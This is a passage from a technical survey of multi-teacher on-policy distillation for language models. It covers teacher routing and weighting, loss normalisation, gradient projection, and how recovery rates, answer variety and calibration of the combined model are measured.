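The recovery rate here compares average scores, so a student that outscores the specialist in one skill can make up for shortfalls in others. In perception, the student outscored the specialist by 1.3 points. If its perception score were capped at the specialist's, the full recipe would have recovered 91%, still well ahead of IM-MOPD.

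The differences in actual scores are small. The specialists had gained only 3.6 points on average, so one point on the tests equals 28 percentage points of recovery. The full recipe leads IM-MOPD by about 0.6 points. Refinement clearly helped general reasoning, but the rise in perception, which refinement did not target, equals more than half of the net gain across the six skills.

### Which steps mattered

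The team also changed one part of the main stage at a time. The rates below are from before refinement.

| Change | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3% |
| No replay of errors | 85.3% |
| Randomly chosen prompts | 77.4% |
| Loss on shared tokens only | 75.5% |
| Start from a fine-tuned student | 75.1% |
| Single-token loss | 72.6% |
| Start from the original student | 71.4% |
| No self-teacher | 60.8% |
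| Forward KL | 44.6% |

Without the self-teacher, general reasoning ended about two points below the original student, and the student's KL from the merged model kept rising beyond 0.3. With the self-teacher, the KL levelled off at about 0.12. Too much anchoring was also harmful, as doubling the self-teacher's weight reduced recovery by nine percentage points. This may be because a frozen earlier model pulls the student back, as in the backwards distillation that Li and colleagues tried.

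Random prompts produced higher overlap and lower distillation loss than selected prompts, but a worse student. The student and specialist probably already agreed on most random prompts, which left little to learn. The team therefore interprets overlap and loss together. If both are high, the student already considers the right tokens but gives them the wrong probabilities, which training can correct. If loss is high and overlap is low, the team recommends raising overlap first. The team says it has not validated these rules, and it chooses checkpoints by their test scores.

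The result for shared tokens conflicts with that of Li and colleagues, who found that training only on tokens in both models' lists worked as well as training on the student's whole list. The distance between the specialists and the student may explain the difference, because more of what the student could learn from a distant specialist is outside the student's list.

Some of the ablations are stronger evidence than others. Removing the self-teacher lowered the test score by about 1.1 points, but removing error replay lowered it by only about 0.2, and the paper does not report repeated runs. The low learning rate that weakens the paper's fine-tuning baseline may also have weakened the fine-tuned starting point.

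### An open replication and undisclosed tests

The team repeated the experiment with the five public specialists from *No Pain, More Gain*. The recipe recovered 95.7% before refinement and 97.5% afterwards, compared with 94.1% for IM-MOPD. The recipe's lead after refinement was 3.4 percentage points (about 0.9 points on the tests), compared with 17.2 in the company's own setting.

IM-MOPD produced models with almost the same scores in both papers, but *Branch and Consolidate* reports a recovery rate of 94.1%, while IM-MOPD's own paper, *No Pain, More Gain*, reports 86.9%. The rates differ because *No Pain, More Gain* calculates a recovery rate for each skill and then averages the rates, whereas *Branch and Consolidate* compares average scores, which gives tool use more weight because the tool-use specialist gained the most. By *Branch and Consolidate*'s method, the original IM-MOPD run would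 have recovered about 95%.

Plain MOPD scored 52.6 on tool use in the replication and 7.9 in the original. The change of method does not explain this difference. Much of it may come from the loss, which the replication computed over 32 tokens plus the rest and the original computed over single tokens. The choice of loss may therefore explain some of plain MOPD's poor results with distant specialists.

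Outsiders can't check most of Kuaishou's results. The company tested four of the six skills only on internal tests that the paper does not disclose, and instruction following partly on such tests. It tested only general reasoning entirely on public tests, where the full recipe recovered 92% of the specialist's gain, compared with 58% for IM-MOPD and 15% for plain MOPD. Starting from a merged model requires specialists with the student's architecture, and the experiments do not cover teachers larger than the student. Kuaishou has used the recipe internally with dozens of specialists, but reports that with that many, training long enough for the slowest skills becomes expensive.

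## When teachers disagree: routing, weighting and filtering

Several teachers can interfere with one another even when the student could learn well from each alone. Two teachers may favour different next tokens in the same context. Their updates may push the same parameters in opposite directions, even on unrelated prompts. One teacher's updates may also be so large that the student learns little from the others. Each problem has its own remedies, and in experiments so far, differences in update size have done the most damage.

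### Two targets for one token

Suppose a user asks how many days are in six weeks, and the student is about to write its first word. A mathematics specialist would usually begin with "First" and work through the calculation, while an instruction-following specialist would usually just write "42". Either might begin with "The". The last two rows of the table show what a student would learn from both teachers at once.

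| | "First" | "The" | "42" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Instruction-following specialist | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Student, averaged forward KL | 0.405 | 0.19 | 0.405 |
| Student, averaged reverse KL | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

Let $p_i(v)$ be the probability that teacher $i$ gives to token $v$, and $K$ the number of teachers. Forward KL depends on the student only through the sum of $-p_i(v)\log q(v)$, so averaging it over the teachers replaces $p_i$ with the teachers' mean. The best student is then

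$$q(v) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i p_i(v)$$

The average of the reverse KLs is

$$\sum_v q(v)\Big[\log q(v) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \log p_i(v)\Big]$$

This averages the teachers' logarithms instead of their probabilities. The best student is therefore the geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$q(v) \propto \prod_i p_i(v)^{1/K}$$

The first student picks one teacher's opening or the other's at random. The second student mostly writes "The", which neither teacher favours, because the geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities is low for any token that either teacher gives almost no probability. Copying either teacher exactly would give an average reverse KL of 1.73, compared with 1.00 for the second student's compromise.

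Averaging also does harm when the teachers don't directly conflict, because specialists that have learned nothing about a situation dilute what another has learned. Suppose the starting model gives "wait" a probability of 0.10 at some point in a proof. Training raises this to 0.80 in the mathematics specialist and leaves it at 0.10 in the programming specialist. The arithmetic mean is 0.45, and the geometric mean is 0.40 if all other tokens are treated as one. With four unchanged specialists instead of one, these means fall to 0.24 and 0.19.

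### Why most systems send each prompt to one teacher

Most developers avoid averaging by routing each prompt to the specialist for its domain. The student then has a single target for each prompt and can learn from the prompt which behaviour is appropriate. Routing also saves compute, because only one specialist has to process each rollout.

The measured advantage of routing by domain over averaging the teachers' probabilities is modest. In *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, students of 9, 4 and 2 billion parameters each learned from three specialists of their own size. Compared with routing, averaging changed the average test score by −0.4, −0.7 and +0.3 points respectively.

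Direct disagreement may be rare. Gao and colleagues had all three of their specialists score every token the student wrote, and recorded the difference between the highest and lowest log-probability. The average difference was 0.126, which means the highest probability was about 1.13 times the lowest. Only 0.62% of tokens had a difference above 1, a factor of about 2.7. Disagreement was most common in instruction following, where 3.9% of tokens had a difference above 1. In the example above, the difference for "First" is 4.4.

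Gao and colleagues then tried to reduce the conflict. Leaving the most disputed 1%, 5% or 20% of tokens out of the loss lowered the average score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, so those tokens probably contain some of the specialists' expertise. They also tried averaging the teachers' log-probabilities where these differed by 1 or less, and using only the routed teacher elsewhere. This lowered the score by 0.8 points, even though it averaged the teachers only where they nearly agreed. Averaging may have diluted what each specialist had learned, much of which may consist of many small changes in probability.

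These measurements cover only tokens that the student wrote, so they miss disagreement about tokens it rarely writes. They also cover only specialists trained from a single checkpoint by reinforcement learning, which tends to keep the specialists close together.

Routing leaves other problems unsolved. A prompt may belong to two domains, such as a request for a program that solves an equation. *MOPD-Router* notes that ordinary chat data often has no reliable domain labels. If similar prompts have different labels, the student is trained to match different teachers on them and still ends up averaging the teachers. Even when the label is correct, the chosen specialist may get the question wrong. Routing also does not determine how strongly each domain's updates affect the student, because every domain trains the same parameters.

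### Choosing teachers token by token

*MOPD-Router* does without labels. Every specialist scores every token of a rollout, and a rule sets each specialist's weight at that token. The paper compares three rules:

- **Entropy** gives more weight to the specialists that are most certain of the next token.
- **Novelty** gives more weight to specialists that differ from the student over tokens that both consider likely.
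- **ExpertAlign** keeps only specialists whose corrections agree with what they learned in their own training.

ExpertAlign compares two lists of numbers over the student's 16 most likely tokens. If $b$ is the model from which the specialists started and $q$ is the student, then for specialist $i$ the lists are

$$e_i(v) = \log p_i(v) - \log b(v), \qquad d_i(v) = \log p_i(v) - \log q(v)$$

The first list is the change that specialist training made, and the second is the change that the specialist would now make to the student. ExpertAlign compares them by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite ways. It drops any specialist whose cosine is negative or practically zero. It weights the rest either equally or in proportion to their cosines, and if none remain, training skips the token.

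Suppose training the mathematics specialist raised its log-probability of "thus" by 1.0 and lowered that of "maybe" by 1.0. If the student has made half of this change, the specialist would move it by a further +0.5 and −0.5. The cosine is 1, so ExpertAlign keeps the specialist. If the student has gone beyond the specialist, the correction might be −0.3 and +0.3. The cosine is then −1, so ExpertAlign excludes the specialist, which would have pulled the student back towards its starting point.

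The first test used 30,000 chat prompts and 30,000 mathematics problems that require running code, all without teacher labels. The table shows average scores, in per cent, on nine benchmarks of mathematics, programming and instruction following.

| Rule | Student with 1.7 billion parameters | Student with 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All specialists equally | 34.5 | 47.9 |
| Entropy | 34.7 | 48.1 |
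| Novelty | 36.7 | 50.3 |
| ExpertAlign | 38.6 | 53.8 |

Weighting by certainty was hardly better than equal weighting, probably because a specialist's certainty can be high for reasons unrelated to its expertise. ExpertAlign also beat ordinary routing by 3.95 points on prompts with domain labels, without using the labels.

The source of ExpertAlign's gain is less clear than its definition suggests. The four-billion-parameter student starts as the model its specialists were trained from, so at the first update $q$ equals $b$ and the two lists are identical. Nearly every specialist then passes with a cosine of 1, which makes the method close to equal weighting. Its advantage must come mainly from later updates, after the student has diverged from that starting model. ExpertAlign also takes more compute than routing, because all the specialists and their starting model must score each rollout.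 With twelve specialists, that means thirteen scoring passes instead of one.

*Beyond Teacher Assignment* tested a simpler rule that sends each rollout to the specialist that disagrees with it most, meaning the one that gives it the lowest average log-probability. All three students scored within 0.3 points of their scores under routing by domain.

A developer can also use the specialist's change as the target itself. With $q_0$ for the student's starting model and $b_i$ for the model from which teacher $i$ started, the target becomes

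$$\text{target}_i(v) \propto q_0(v)\,\frac{p_i(v)}{b_i(v)}$$

Suppose an outside teacher writes "Hence" where the student would write "So", and did the same before its specialist training. The ratio for "Hence" is then 1, so the student keeps its own wording and learns only what the training changed. Lightning OPD 2.0, which *Beyond Teacher Assignment* describes briefly, has a similar aim and removes recurring style differences from the comparison between a teacher and a reference model. For same-origin teachers, $b_i$ equals $q_0$, so the two cancel and the target is the specialist's ordinary probabilities. Transferring changes can therefore help only with teachers of a different origin. Dividing by a very small $b_i(v)$ can also make the target erratic.

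### Admitting only teachers that answered correctly

A specialist is better than the others in its domain only on average. *Learn from Whoever Is Right* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained specialists in chemistry, materials science and physics and had each one answer every multiple-choice question in the training set. The specialist for the question's own subject was right 52.9% of the time, and at least one of the three was right on 65.7% of the questions. Routing by subject would therefore have used a teacher with a wrong answer on 12.8% of the questions when a specialist in another subject had the right one.

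MT-SDPO uses a teacher on a question only if the teacher answered it correctly. A program checks the teachers' answers once, before training. During training, the student writes eight rollouts for each question. When a rollout is wrong, each teacher admitted for that question writes a short critique of it, and a filter rejects any critique that gives away the correct option. A slowly updated copy of the student is given the question, the remaining critiques, and a correct rollout from the same group, if there is one. The student learns to match this copy's token probabilities without seeing the critiques or the correct rollout. Because the teachers contribute written critiques, their probabilities don't need to be averaged, and they could use different tokenizers.

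Training began from a student that had already learned all three subjects. With Qwen3-8B, the score in the weakest subject rose by 14.8 points and the average by 4.6. The gap between the best and worst subjects shrank from 21.0 points to 5.3. The scores of smaller Qwen3 students became more even across subjects, but their average did not improve. OLMo-3-7B, a model from another family, improved on all three measures. None of the methods helped Llama-3.1-8B, whose scores were already even. Each subject had only 79 test questions, so a single question is worth 1.3 points.

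The filter depends on questions with known answers, so it could not select a teacher for creative writing or for conduct towards users. A teacher can also pass the filter by guessing on multiple-choice questions. As He and colleagues note, the filter checks one stored answer, not the critique the teacher writes later, which may be wrong even if the answer was right.

### How averaging over tokens sets hidden weights

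Once each prompt has a teacher, the loss still has to combine prompts from different domains. A common choice is to average over all the tokens in a batch, which weights each domain in proportion to the length of its responses.

*Branch and Consolidate* reports the average response length in each of its six specialists' domains. The third column shows the share each domain would have based on length alone, if all domains had the same number of prompts. The last two columns compare a student trained with the token average to one trained with equal domain weights.

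| Skill | Tokens per response | Share of the loss | Score, token average | Score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2,800 | 15% | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Perception | 1,100 | 6% | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| Business tasks with tools | 5,400 | 30% | 71.3 | 74.4 |
| Business understanding | 2,000 | 11% | 81.6 | 81.7 |
| General reasoning | 5,500 | 30% | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| Domain reasoning | 1,300 | 7% | 68.0 | 69.7 |

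The token average reduced the recovery rate from 91.3% to 60.7% and lowered test scores by 1.1 points. The harm was not limited to short responses. On business tasks with tools, the student ended below the starting model's 72.9, even though these tasks had the largest share of the training loss and that share grew during training.

The paper's own loss averages in three steps:

$$L = \frac{1}{R}\sum_r \frac{1}{n_r}\sum_x \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \ell_t$$

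Here $\ell_t$ is the loss at one token, $|y|$ the length of the response to prompt $x$, $n_r$ the number of prompts for teacher $r$ in the batch, and $R$ the number of teachers. The innermost average gives a long response the same weight as a short one, and the outermost gives every teacher the same weight. Both averages affect recovery. When the team kept equal weights for the teachers but averaged over tokens within each domain, recovery was 76.0%, about halfway between the two results.

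The imbalance can be far greater. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, responses in mathematics and programming averaged about 10,500 tokens, while instruction-following responses averaged 409. Instruction following made up 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens. The student also fell furthest behind in instruction following, scoring 6.2 points below one that learned from the instruction-following specialist alone. The shortfall in mathematics was 1.9 points.

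### Equal budgets and moving budgets

Instruction-following would have needed 33.6 times as many prompts to make up a third of the tokens, which would not have been practical. Gao and colleagues instead multiply each domain's loss by its target share of the tokens divided by its actual share. With a target of one third for each domain, an instruction-following token counts about 33 times as much as before, and a mathematics or programming token about two-thirds as much.

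Equal token budgets do not keep the domains' influence on training equal, because the size of each update also depends on how far the student still is from its teacher. Gao and colleagues therefore next give more weight to domains where the gap is still large. Let $m_d$ be the recent average size of the token scores in domain $d$, and $\bar m$ its average over the domains. The method multiplies the domain's weight by $m_d/\bar m$, within limits of 0.05 and 20, and rescales all the weights to keep the total loss the same. During training, the budget for instruction following fell from 34.5% to 17.1%, while programming received more than half on average.

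The third change deals with stale scores. To save time, a system may make several updates from one batch of rollouts. The student's probabilities change after the first update, while the teacher's stay valid, so Gao and colleagues recompute only the student's part of the score before each update. This adds no measurable overhead.

| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Instruction following | Average |
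|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MOPD, one update per batch | 21.3 | 19.3 | 43.6 | 28.1 |
| Equal token budgets | 20.6 | 19.6 | 47.5 | 29.2 |
| Budgets that follow the gap | 21.0 | 19.3 | 49.5 | 29.9 |
| Plain MOPD, larger batch with four updates | 21.6 | 19.7 | 46.5 | 29.3 |
| The same, with budgets that follow the gap | 23.1 | 21.1 | 47.2 | 30.4 |
| The same, with refreshed scores | 22.4 | 21.7 | 49.6 | 31.2 |

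Part of the rise in recovery from 36% to 83% came from the larger batches, which alone raised it to 54% (fourth row). The two weighting rules then added 1.15 points to the average score, and the refreshed scores added 0.81.

Gao and colleagues also tried the opposite rule, giving more weight to domains with a small gap. As the student approached the instruction-following specialist, the weight for that domain more than tripled. The extra weight brought the student closer still, which raised the weight again, until training collapsed at step 74.

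A scheduler can adjust how many prompts come from each domain instead of changing the loss. In *D^3-MOPD* (2026), a separate program tracks each domain's reverse KL during training. It estimates how much the student still has to learn in each domain and how fast it is learning, then draws more prompts from domains that are still improving. With four specialists and a student based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, this closed 97% of the average gap to the specialists, compared with 63% for plain MOPD, and reached plain MOPD's best score in about a third of the rollout steps.

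*Branch and Consolidate* tested versions of both ideas. In its own recipe, adaptive sampling lowered recovery by 2.1 percentage points and equal token shares lowered it by 3.0, compared with fixed equal weights. These differences amount to about 0.1 points or less on the tests, so they show only that moving budgets had no visible benefit in a recipe that already weighted the teachers equally. Added to plain MOPD, the same mechanisms raised recovery from 30.0% to 65.9% and 69.2%. The paper tested a modified version of Gao and colleagues' method that equalised token shares by changing how often it drew each kind of prompt.

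The Kuaishou team recommends keeping the weights fixed and training for longer because, it argues, loss and overlap vary too much between updates to show reliably when a skill has stopped improving. In its runs, skills that stopped improving early did not get worse while the others caught up. A falling KL can also be misleading, as the team's test with randomly chosen prompts showed. A scheduler is more useful with dozens of specialists, when waiting for the slowest skill takes a lot of compute.

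### Why normalisation helped in one study and hurt in another

*Beyond Teacher Assignment* balances the teachers by the spread of their feedback. Its method, DN-MOPD, measures the standard deviation of the advantages in each domain, $\sigma_d$, and in the whole batch, $\sigma_{\text{all}}$. It then multiplies all of a domain's advantages by

$$w_d = \text{clip}\Big(\frac{\sigma_{\text{all}}}{\sigma_d},\ 0.25,\ 4\Big)$$

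where "clip" keeps the result between 0.25 and 4. The multiplier is positive, so a token that the teacher encourages remains encouraged. If a domain's advantages spread twice as widely as those of the whole batch, its multiplier is 0.5.

In the first batch, feedback on instruction following was 2.3 to 4.4 times as spread out as feedback across the whole batch, and feedback on mathematics was about half as spread out. Instruction following at first supplied 94% of the gradient in the 4-billion-parameter student. This student scored 52.2% in mathematics before distillation, 50.2% after plain MOPD and 54.0% after DN-MOPD. Over all six tests, DN-MOPD beat plain MOPD by 1.2 points for the 9-billion-parameter student, 2.2 points for the 4-billion and 2.4 points for the 2-billion.

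Most of this gain came from reducing the weight of instruction following. Its multiplier was at the lower limit of 0.25 in most batches. Fixing it there and leaving the other domains alone added 1.8 and 2.2 points in the two smaller students, while doubling only the weight of mathematics added 1.2 and 0.3. For the two larger students, fixed weights of 2 for mathematics, 1 for programming and 0.25 for instruction following did as well as measuring the spread in every batch. Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers and task arithmetic both scored higher than DN-MOPD at every size, though with different training budgets.

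This advice seems to contradict that of Gao and colleagues, who multiplied the weight of instruction following by 33, while DN-MOPD divides it by four. Instruction following supplied about 1% of the tokens in both studies. The difference arises partly because Gao and colleagues averaged over all tokens, whereas *Beyond Teacher Assignment* averaged within each response first, which already gives a short answer as much weight as a long proof. Averaging can't fully explain it, because instruction following would still have supplied 88% of the initial gradient in the second study under a token average. The form of the feedback may also matter. DN-MOPD uses the advantage of the single token that the student wrote, and a few extreme values can dominate this feedback. Gao and colleagues average over the student's 16 most likely tokens, which dampens such extremes. The number of tokens is a poor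 guide to a domain's share of the gradient, so a developer should measure that share before changing the domain's weight.

When the Kuaishou team added spread normalisation to its recipe, recovery fell from 91.3% to 78.8%. The team's loss has no advantages, so it applied the multiplier to each domain's loss instead. This change probably didn't cause the drop, because multiplying a domain's loss changes the gradient in nearly the same way as multiplying its advantages.

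A more likely reason is that the recipe had little imbalance left to correct. It already gives each teacher equal weight, compares many tokens instead of one, and limits the loss at any one position. Multipliers that differ between domains would then have created an imbalance.

Spread may come from a few extreme tokens, in which case reducing it removes noise. It may also show that a specialist differs from the student in many places and has much to teach, in which case normalisation reduces the influence of the most useful teacher. The specialists in *Beyond Teacher Assignment* came from reinforcement learning alone, while Kuaishou's had moved much further from the student. With normalisation, the general reasoning score fell from 76.8 to 75.4, and its specialist was the most distant. Domain reasoning fell slightly more, from 69.7 to 68.0, although its specialist was closer, so distance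 does not fully explain the losses. The overall loss across the tests was also less than half a point. Even the DN-MOPD team found no clear gain in an earlier experiment with Qwen3-4B, so the method is best used when a developer has measured an imbalance.

### When updates pull parameters apart

Two updates can work against each other whatever their sizes. Suppose a model has two parameters, which the mathematics specialist's update would change by (3, 0) and the programming specialist's by (−1, 1). Multiplying the updates entry by entry and adding the results gives their dot product, here −3. A negative value means that a small step along either update makes the other task worse.

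Adding the two updates gives (2, 1). Its dot product with the mathematics update is 6, so mathematics improves, but with the programming update it is −1, so programming gets worse. Projection removes from each update the part that opposes the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{g_2\cdot g_2}\,g_2 \qquad \text{if } g_1\cdot g_2 < 0$$

The mathematics update becomes (1.5, 1.5) and the programming update (0, 1), for a total of (1.5, 2.5). The dot products are now 4.5 and 1, so mathematics improves a little more slowly than before, and programming improves as well.

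Other methods adjust the size of the gradients. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* mentions GradNorm, which sets each task's weight by the size of its gradient, and DTO-KD, which balances a distillation loss against a task loss in a similar way. Both projection and size adjustment are resource-intensive at scale because they require a separate gradient for each domain, and each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. DN-MOPD needs only a few standard deviations per batch.

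The evidence for projection in MOPD is weak. *Branch and Consolidate* tested SF-MOPD, which projects the teachers' updates against a slowly changing average of the student. SF-MOPD recovered 35.2% with Kuaishou's six specialists, compared with 30.0% for plain MOPD, but only 38.1% with five public specialists, compared with 71.0% for plain MOPD. Protecting what the student already knows may also block what it needs to learn. However, a rival team ran these tests with its own version of SF-MOPD, and results from one method can't show whether projection is useful in general.

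If opposing update directions were the main reason a student of several teachers does worse than a student of one, changing the sizes of the updates should help only a little. Yet DN-MOPD's four-billion-parameter student scored 54.0% in mathematics, as high as the 53.9% of a student taught only by the mathematics specialist. Gao and colleagues' plain MOPD student averaged 3.5 points less than three separate students with one teacher each, and their full method reduced the difference to 0.3 points. In these models, at least, opposing updates can account for only a small part of the original drop in scores.

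## Measuring what the combined model has lost

A recovery rate summarizes several tests in one number, so it can be high even when the combined model has lost an entire skill. How much such a loss lowers the rate depends partly on how a study averages the test results.

### Two ways to average recovery

Suppose one specialist gains 20 points over the starting model and another gains 2. The combined model keeps 19.5 points of the first gain and none of the second. With $s_d$, $t_d$ and $c_d$ for the scores of the starting model, specialist and combined model in domain $d$, and $K$ for the number of domains, there are two ways to average:

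$$\text{pooled recovery} = \frac{\sum_d (c_d-s_d)}{\sum_d (t_d-s_d)} = \frac{19.5+0}{20+2} = 89\%$$

$$\text{mean of ratios} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_d \frac{c_d-s_d}{t_d-s_d} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{19.5}{20}+\frac{0}{2}\Big) = 49\%$$

A pooled result weights each domain by how much its specialist gained. The first domain has 91% of the weight here, so losing all of the second specialist's gain barely affects the pooled result.

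Ma and colleagues use the mean of ratios, because otherwise the domains with the most room for improvement would dominate. *No Pain, More Gain* does the same. *Branch and Consolidate* pools, because dividing by a very small gain magnifies chance fluctuations. Xie and colleagues also pool, with a formula adapted from Gao and colleagues, but they add up individual tests instead of domains, so a domain with four tests can count for more than a domain with one.

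Kuaishou's published scores allow both calculations:

| Model | Pooled recovery | Mean of ratios | Weakest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MOPD | 30% | 6% | −219% |
| IM-MOPD | 80% | 76% | 36% |
| Full recipe | 97% | 100% | 84% |

Plain MOPD's recovery of −219% is for business tasks with tools. The specialist had gained only 1.7 points over the starting model on these tasks, and the student ended 3.6 points below the starting model. Mean recovery on the other five skills is 51%. Pooling makes the loss on business tasks look small, and taking the mean of the ratios makes it look very large, so readers also need the scores in points.

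*Branch and Consolidate* also gives each score as a percentage of the specialist's score, which makes every model look better than it is. In general reasoning, plain MOPD reaches 95.8% of the specialist's score, but the starting model was already at 95.0%.

Recovery rates are also less precise than the scores behind them. If all three scores have independent standard errors of $\sigma$ points and the specialist gained $g$ points, a recovery rate $r$ has a standard error of about

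$$\frac{\sigma}{g}\sqrt{1+r^2+(1-r)^2}$$

One run through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Ma and colleagues' combined model recovered 95% of a 15.4-point gain in software, and the formula gives that recovery figure a standard error of 20 percentage points. The true error is probably smaller, because all three models attempted the same tasks and some of the chance variation cancels. If the gain were 2 points, the formula would give a standard error of more than 150 percentage points.

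### Gaps inside a domain, and the choice of baseline

Averages within a domain can also hide losses. Ma and colleagues' combined model recovered 91% of the gain in mathematics, but that figure is the average of 64% on AIME 2025 and 118% on AIME 2026. Each competition has only 30 questions, so the difference may reflect the questions more than the model.

*P$^2$-MOPD* (2026) reports the weakest domain alongside the average. Its tests include a student with 1.7 billion parameters that starts from a task-arithmetic merge and then trains by MOPD. The merge had recovered 44% of the medical specialist's gain. Distillation quickly improved the other three domains but pushed medicine below 44% in all three runs. Medicine still seems to have improved compared with the original model, so the loss appears only in a comparison with the merged model from which distillation began. The paper's own method,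 which also adjusts the merging coefficients during training, recovered 94% to 96% on average at this size.

A baseline can also be too recent to reveal every loss. Kuaishou made its starting model by further pretraining the public Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which lowered the general reasoning score from 77.1 to 75.3. Before refinement, the combined model had a recovery rate of 91.3% and scored 76.8 on general reasoning, still slightly below the public model. A recovery rate measured from the starting model can't show that loss.

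### Skills that no specialist covers

A recovery rate measures only skills that have a specialist. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, other skills fell by a few points on average. Yin, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Slow-Fast Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Capability Preservation*, found a case where such losses were larger than the gains. They combined four specialists in understanding images into one student and tested it on six sets of problems related to the specialists' training and five general sets. The table shows average scores for a student with 8 billion parameters.

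| Model | Specialists' domains | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.2 | 77.2 |
| Plain MOPD | 59.0 | 73.3 |
| MOPD with a penalty for leaving the starting model | 59.1 | 73.8 |
| Slow-Fast MOPD | 60.4 | 76.4 |

Plain MOPD gained 1.8 points in the specialists' domains and lost 3.9 elsewhere. Its score on MMStar, one of the general tests, fell from 72.7 to 63.5.

Slow-Fast MOPD keeps a second copy of the student that changes slowly. After every update, the slow copy's parameters become 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the student's. The method then compares two directions, both as changes in the log-probabilities of the next token:

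$$\eta_s = \log p_{\text{slow}} - \log q, \qquad \eta_i = \log p_i - \log q$$

The first vector points from the student to the slow copy, and the second points from the student to teacher $i$. If their dot product is negative, projection removes the part of the second vector that points away from the slow copy.

Suppose that for three possible tokens $\eta_s$ is (0.1, −0.1, 0) and $\eta_i$ is (−0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Their dot product is −0.06. Projection changes the teacher's direction to (−0.2, −0.2, 0.4), which still raises the third token by as much as before but no longer widens the gap between the first two. A penalty that pulls the student towards the slow copy would instead resist all movement away from it. When Yin and colleagues replaced the projection with such a penalty, the student scored 57.0 in the specialists' domains and 72.3 on the general tests, worse than plain MOPD on both.

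The comparison has weaknesses. It may make plain MOPD look worse than it usually is, because all methods used the same learning rate and the loss as written adds up all four teachers' losses on each response without routing. Kuaishou's version of the method also did much worse when tested on other specialists. The results are better evidence of how much a student can lose outside its specialists' domains than of how to prevent that loss.

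### Variety of answers

Reverse KL lets a student keep one of its teacher's solutions and drop the rest, so a combined model may come to solve every problem in the same way.

The entropy of the student's next-token probabilities is the easiest sign to track. It stayed at about 0.30 throughout Ma and colleagues' training with same-origin specialists, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* reports that entropy shrank without collapsing. When *Branch and Consolidate* replaced its loss with the single-token form, entropy rose from about 0.5 to 0.65 while recovery fell. But entropy is an imperfect measure of variety, because a model can vary its wording and still use the same method every time.

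A better test is to let the model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model made $n$ attempts at a problem and $m$ were correct, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose the starting model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%, and after distillation the rates are 90% and zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 26% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the starting model almost always solves both, while the distilled model can solve only one.

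In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a student with 1.5 billion parameters. They used two teachers, each trained by reinforcement learning from the student's starting checkpoint, and distilled each into the student separately. Distilling the better teacher raised the student's accuracy on three years of AIME problems from 20.9% to 37.1%, compared with the teacher's 39.3%. The student's lead over the starting model shrank as the number of attempts grew, and disappeared by 256 attempts.

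The team then looked for problems that only the distilled students could solve. For each candidate, they gave the starting model another 768 attempts and checked the solutions by hand, after which no such problem remained. The starting model could solve 73 of the 90 problems, and the two students solved 65 and 63 of those. This suggests that the students can solve a narrower range of problems, but only the starting model got extra attempts. The students might have solved some of the problems they missed if they had been given as many.

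Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with a different student and up to 1,024 attempts. Distillation helped most at 64 attempts or fewer, and the base model caught up when given more.

These experiments suggest that on-policy distillation mainly makes good answers more frequent, at least in mathematics with small models. A student trained on its own rollouts can hardly learn a solution it never writes. Fine-tuning on a teacher's rollouts does not have this limit, and Cui and colleagues cite earlier work in which this fine-tuning let a model solve a wider range of problems. Merging weights can also add behaviour that the student never sampled.

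### Solutions the teachers did not know

Developers may also want a combined model to solve problems that no specialist could solve, perhaps by using two skills together. A recovery rate above 100% is weak evidence of this, because the student may only be more consistent on problems that a specialist already solved sometimes. A direct test would be to give the student, the starting model and every specialist the same large number of attempts, then count the problems that only the student solves. Cui and colleagues' audit compared the student with the starting model in this way, but not with the specialists.

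Distillation alone does little to encourage a student to explore solutions that its specialist considers unlikely. If the student finds a correct one, the update makes it rarer. Rewards for correct answers can counteract this, as in Czarnecki and colleagues' grid worlds, but reinforcement learning needs some correct attempts to reward. A loss of variety may therefore do the most harm in the next stage of training. Song and Zheng also list the capacity for later learning among the things distillation can change. A developer can test this capacity by giving the starting model and the combined model the same short run of reinforcement learning and comparing how much each improves.

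### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Reverse KL could damage calibration without lowering accuracy.

Suppose a specialist is given 100 similar questions, each with two plausible answers, and assigns the first a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4. If the first is right 60 times and the second 40 times, the specialist is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose the student assigns the first answer 0.9. If each model always gives its most likely answer, both are right 60 times. If they pick answers at random according to their probabilities, the specialist is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) and the student 58%. The student's recovery rate could then exceed 100%, although it has learned nothing new and is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

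The expected calibration error measures this. It sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert a_b - f_b\rvert$$

where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, $a_b$ is the share that are correct and $f_b$ is their average confidence. If each model gives its most likely answer, the specialist's error is zero and the student's is 0.30.

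Published recovery rates measure only accuracy, so they cannot show whether MOPD has this effect in practice. A student that matched its specialist exactly would also copy any poor calibration the specialist had, so it makes sense to measure the calibration of the starting model and the specialists too. For long answers, where no single token reflects the model's confidence, a developer can ask the model to state its confidence or count how often repeated attempts agree.

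### When the teacher's scores favour bad text

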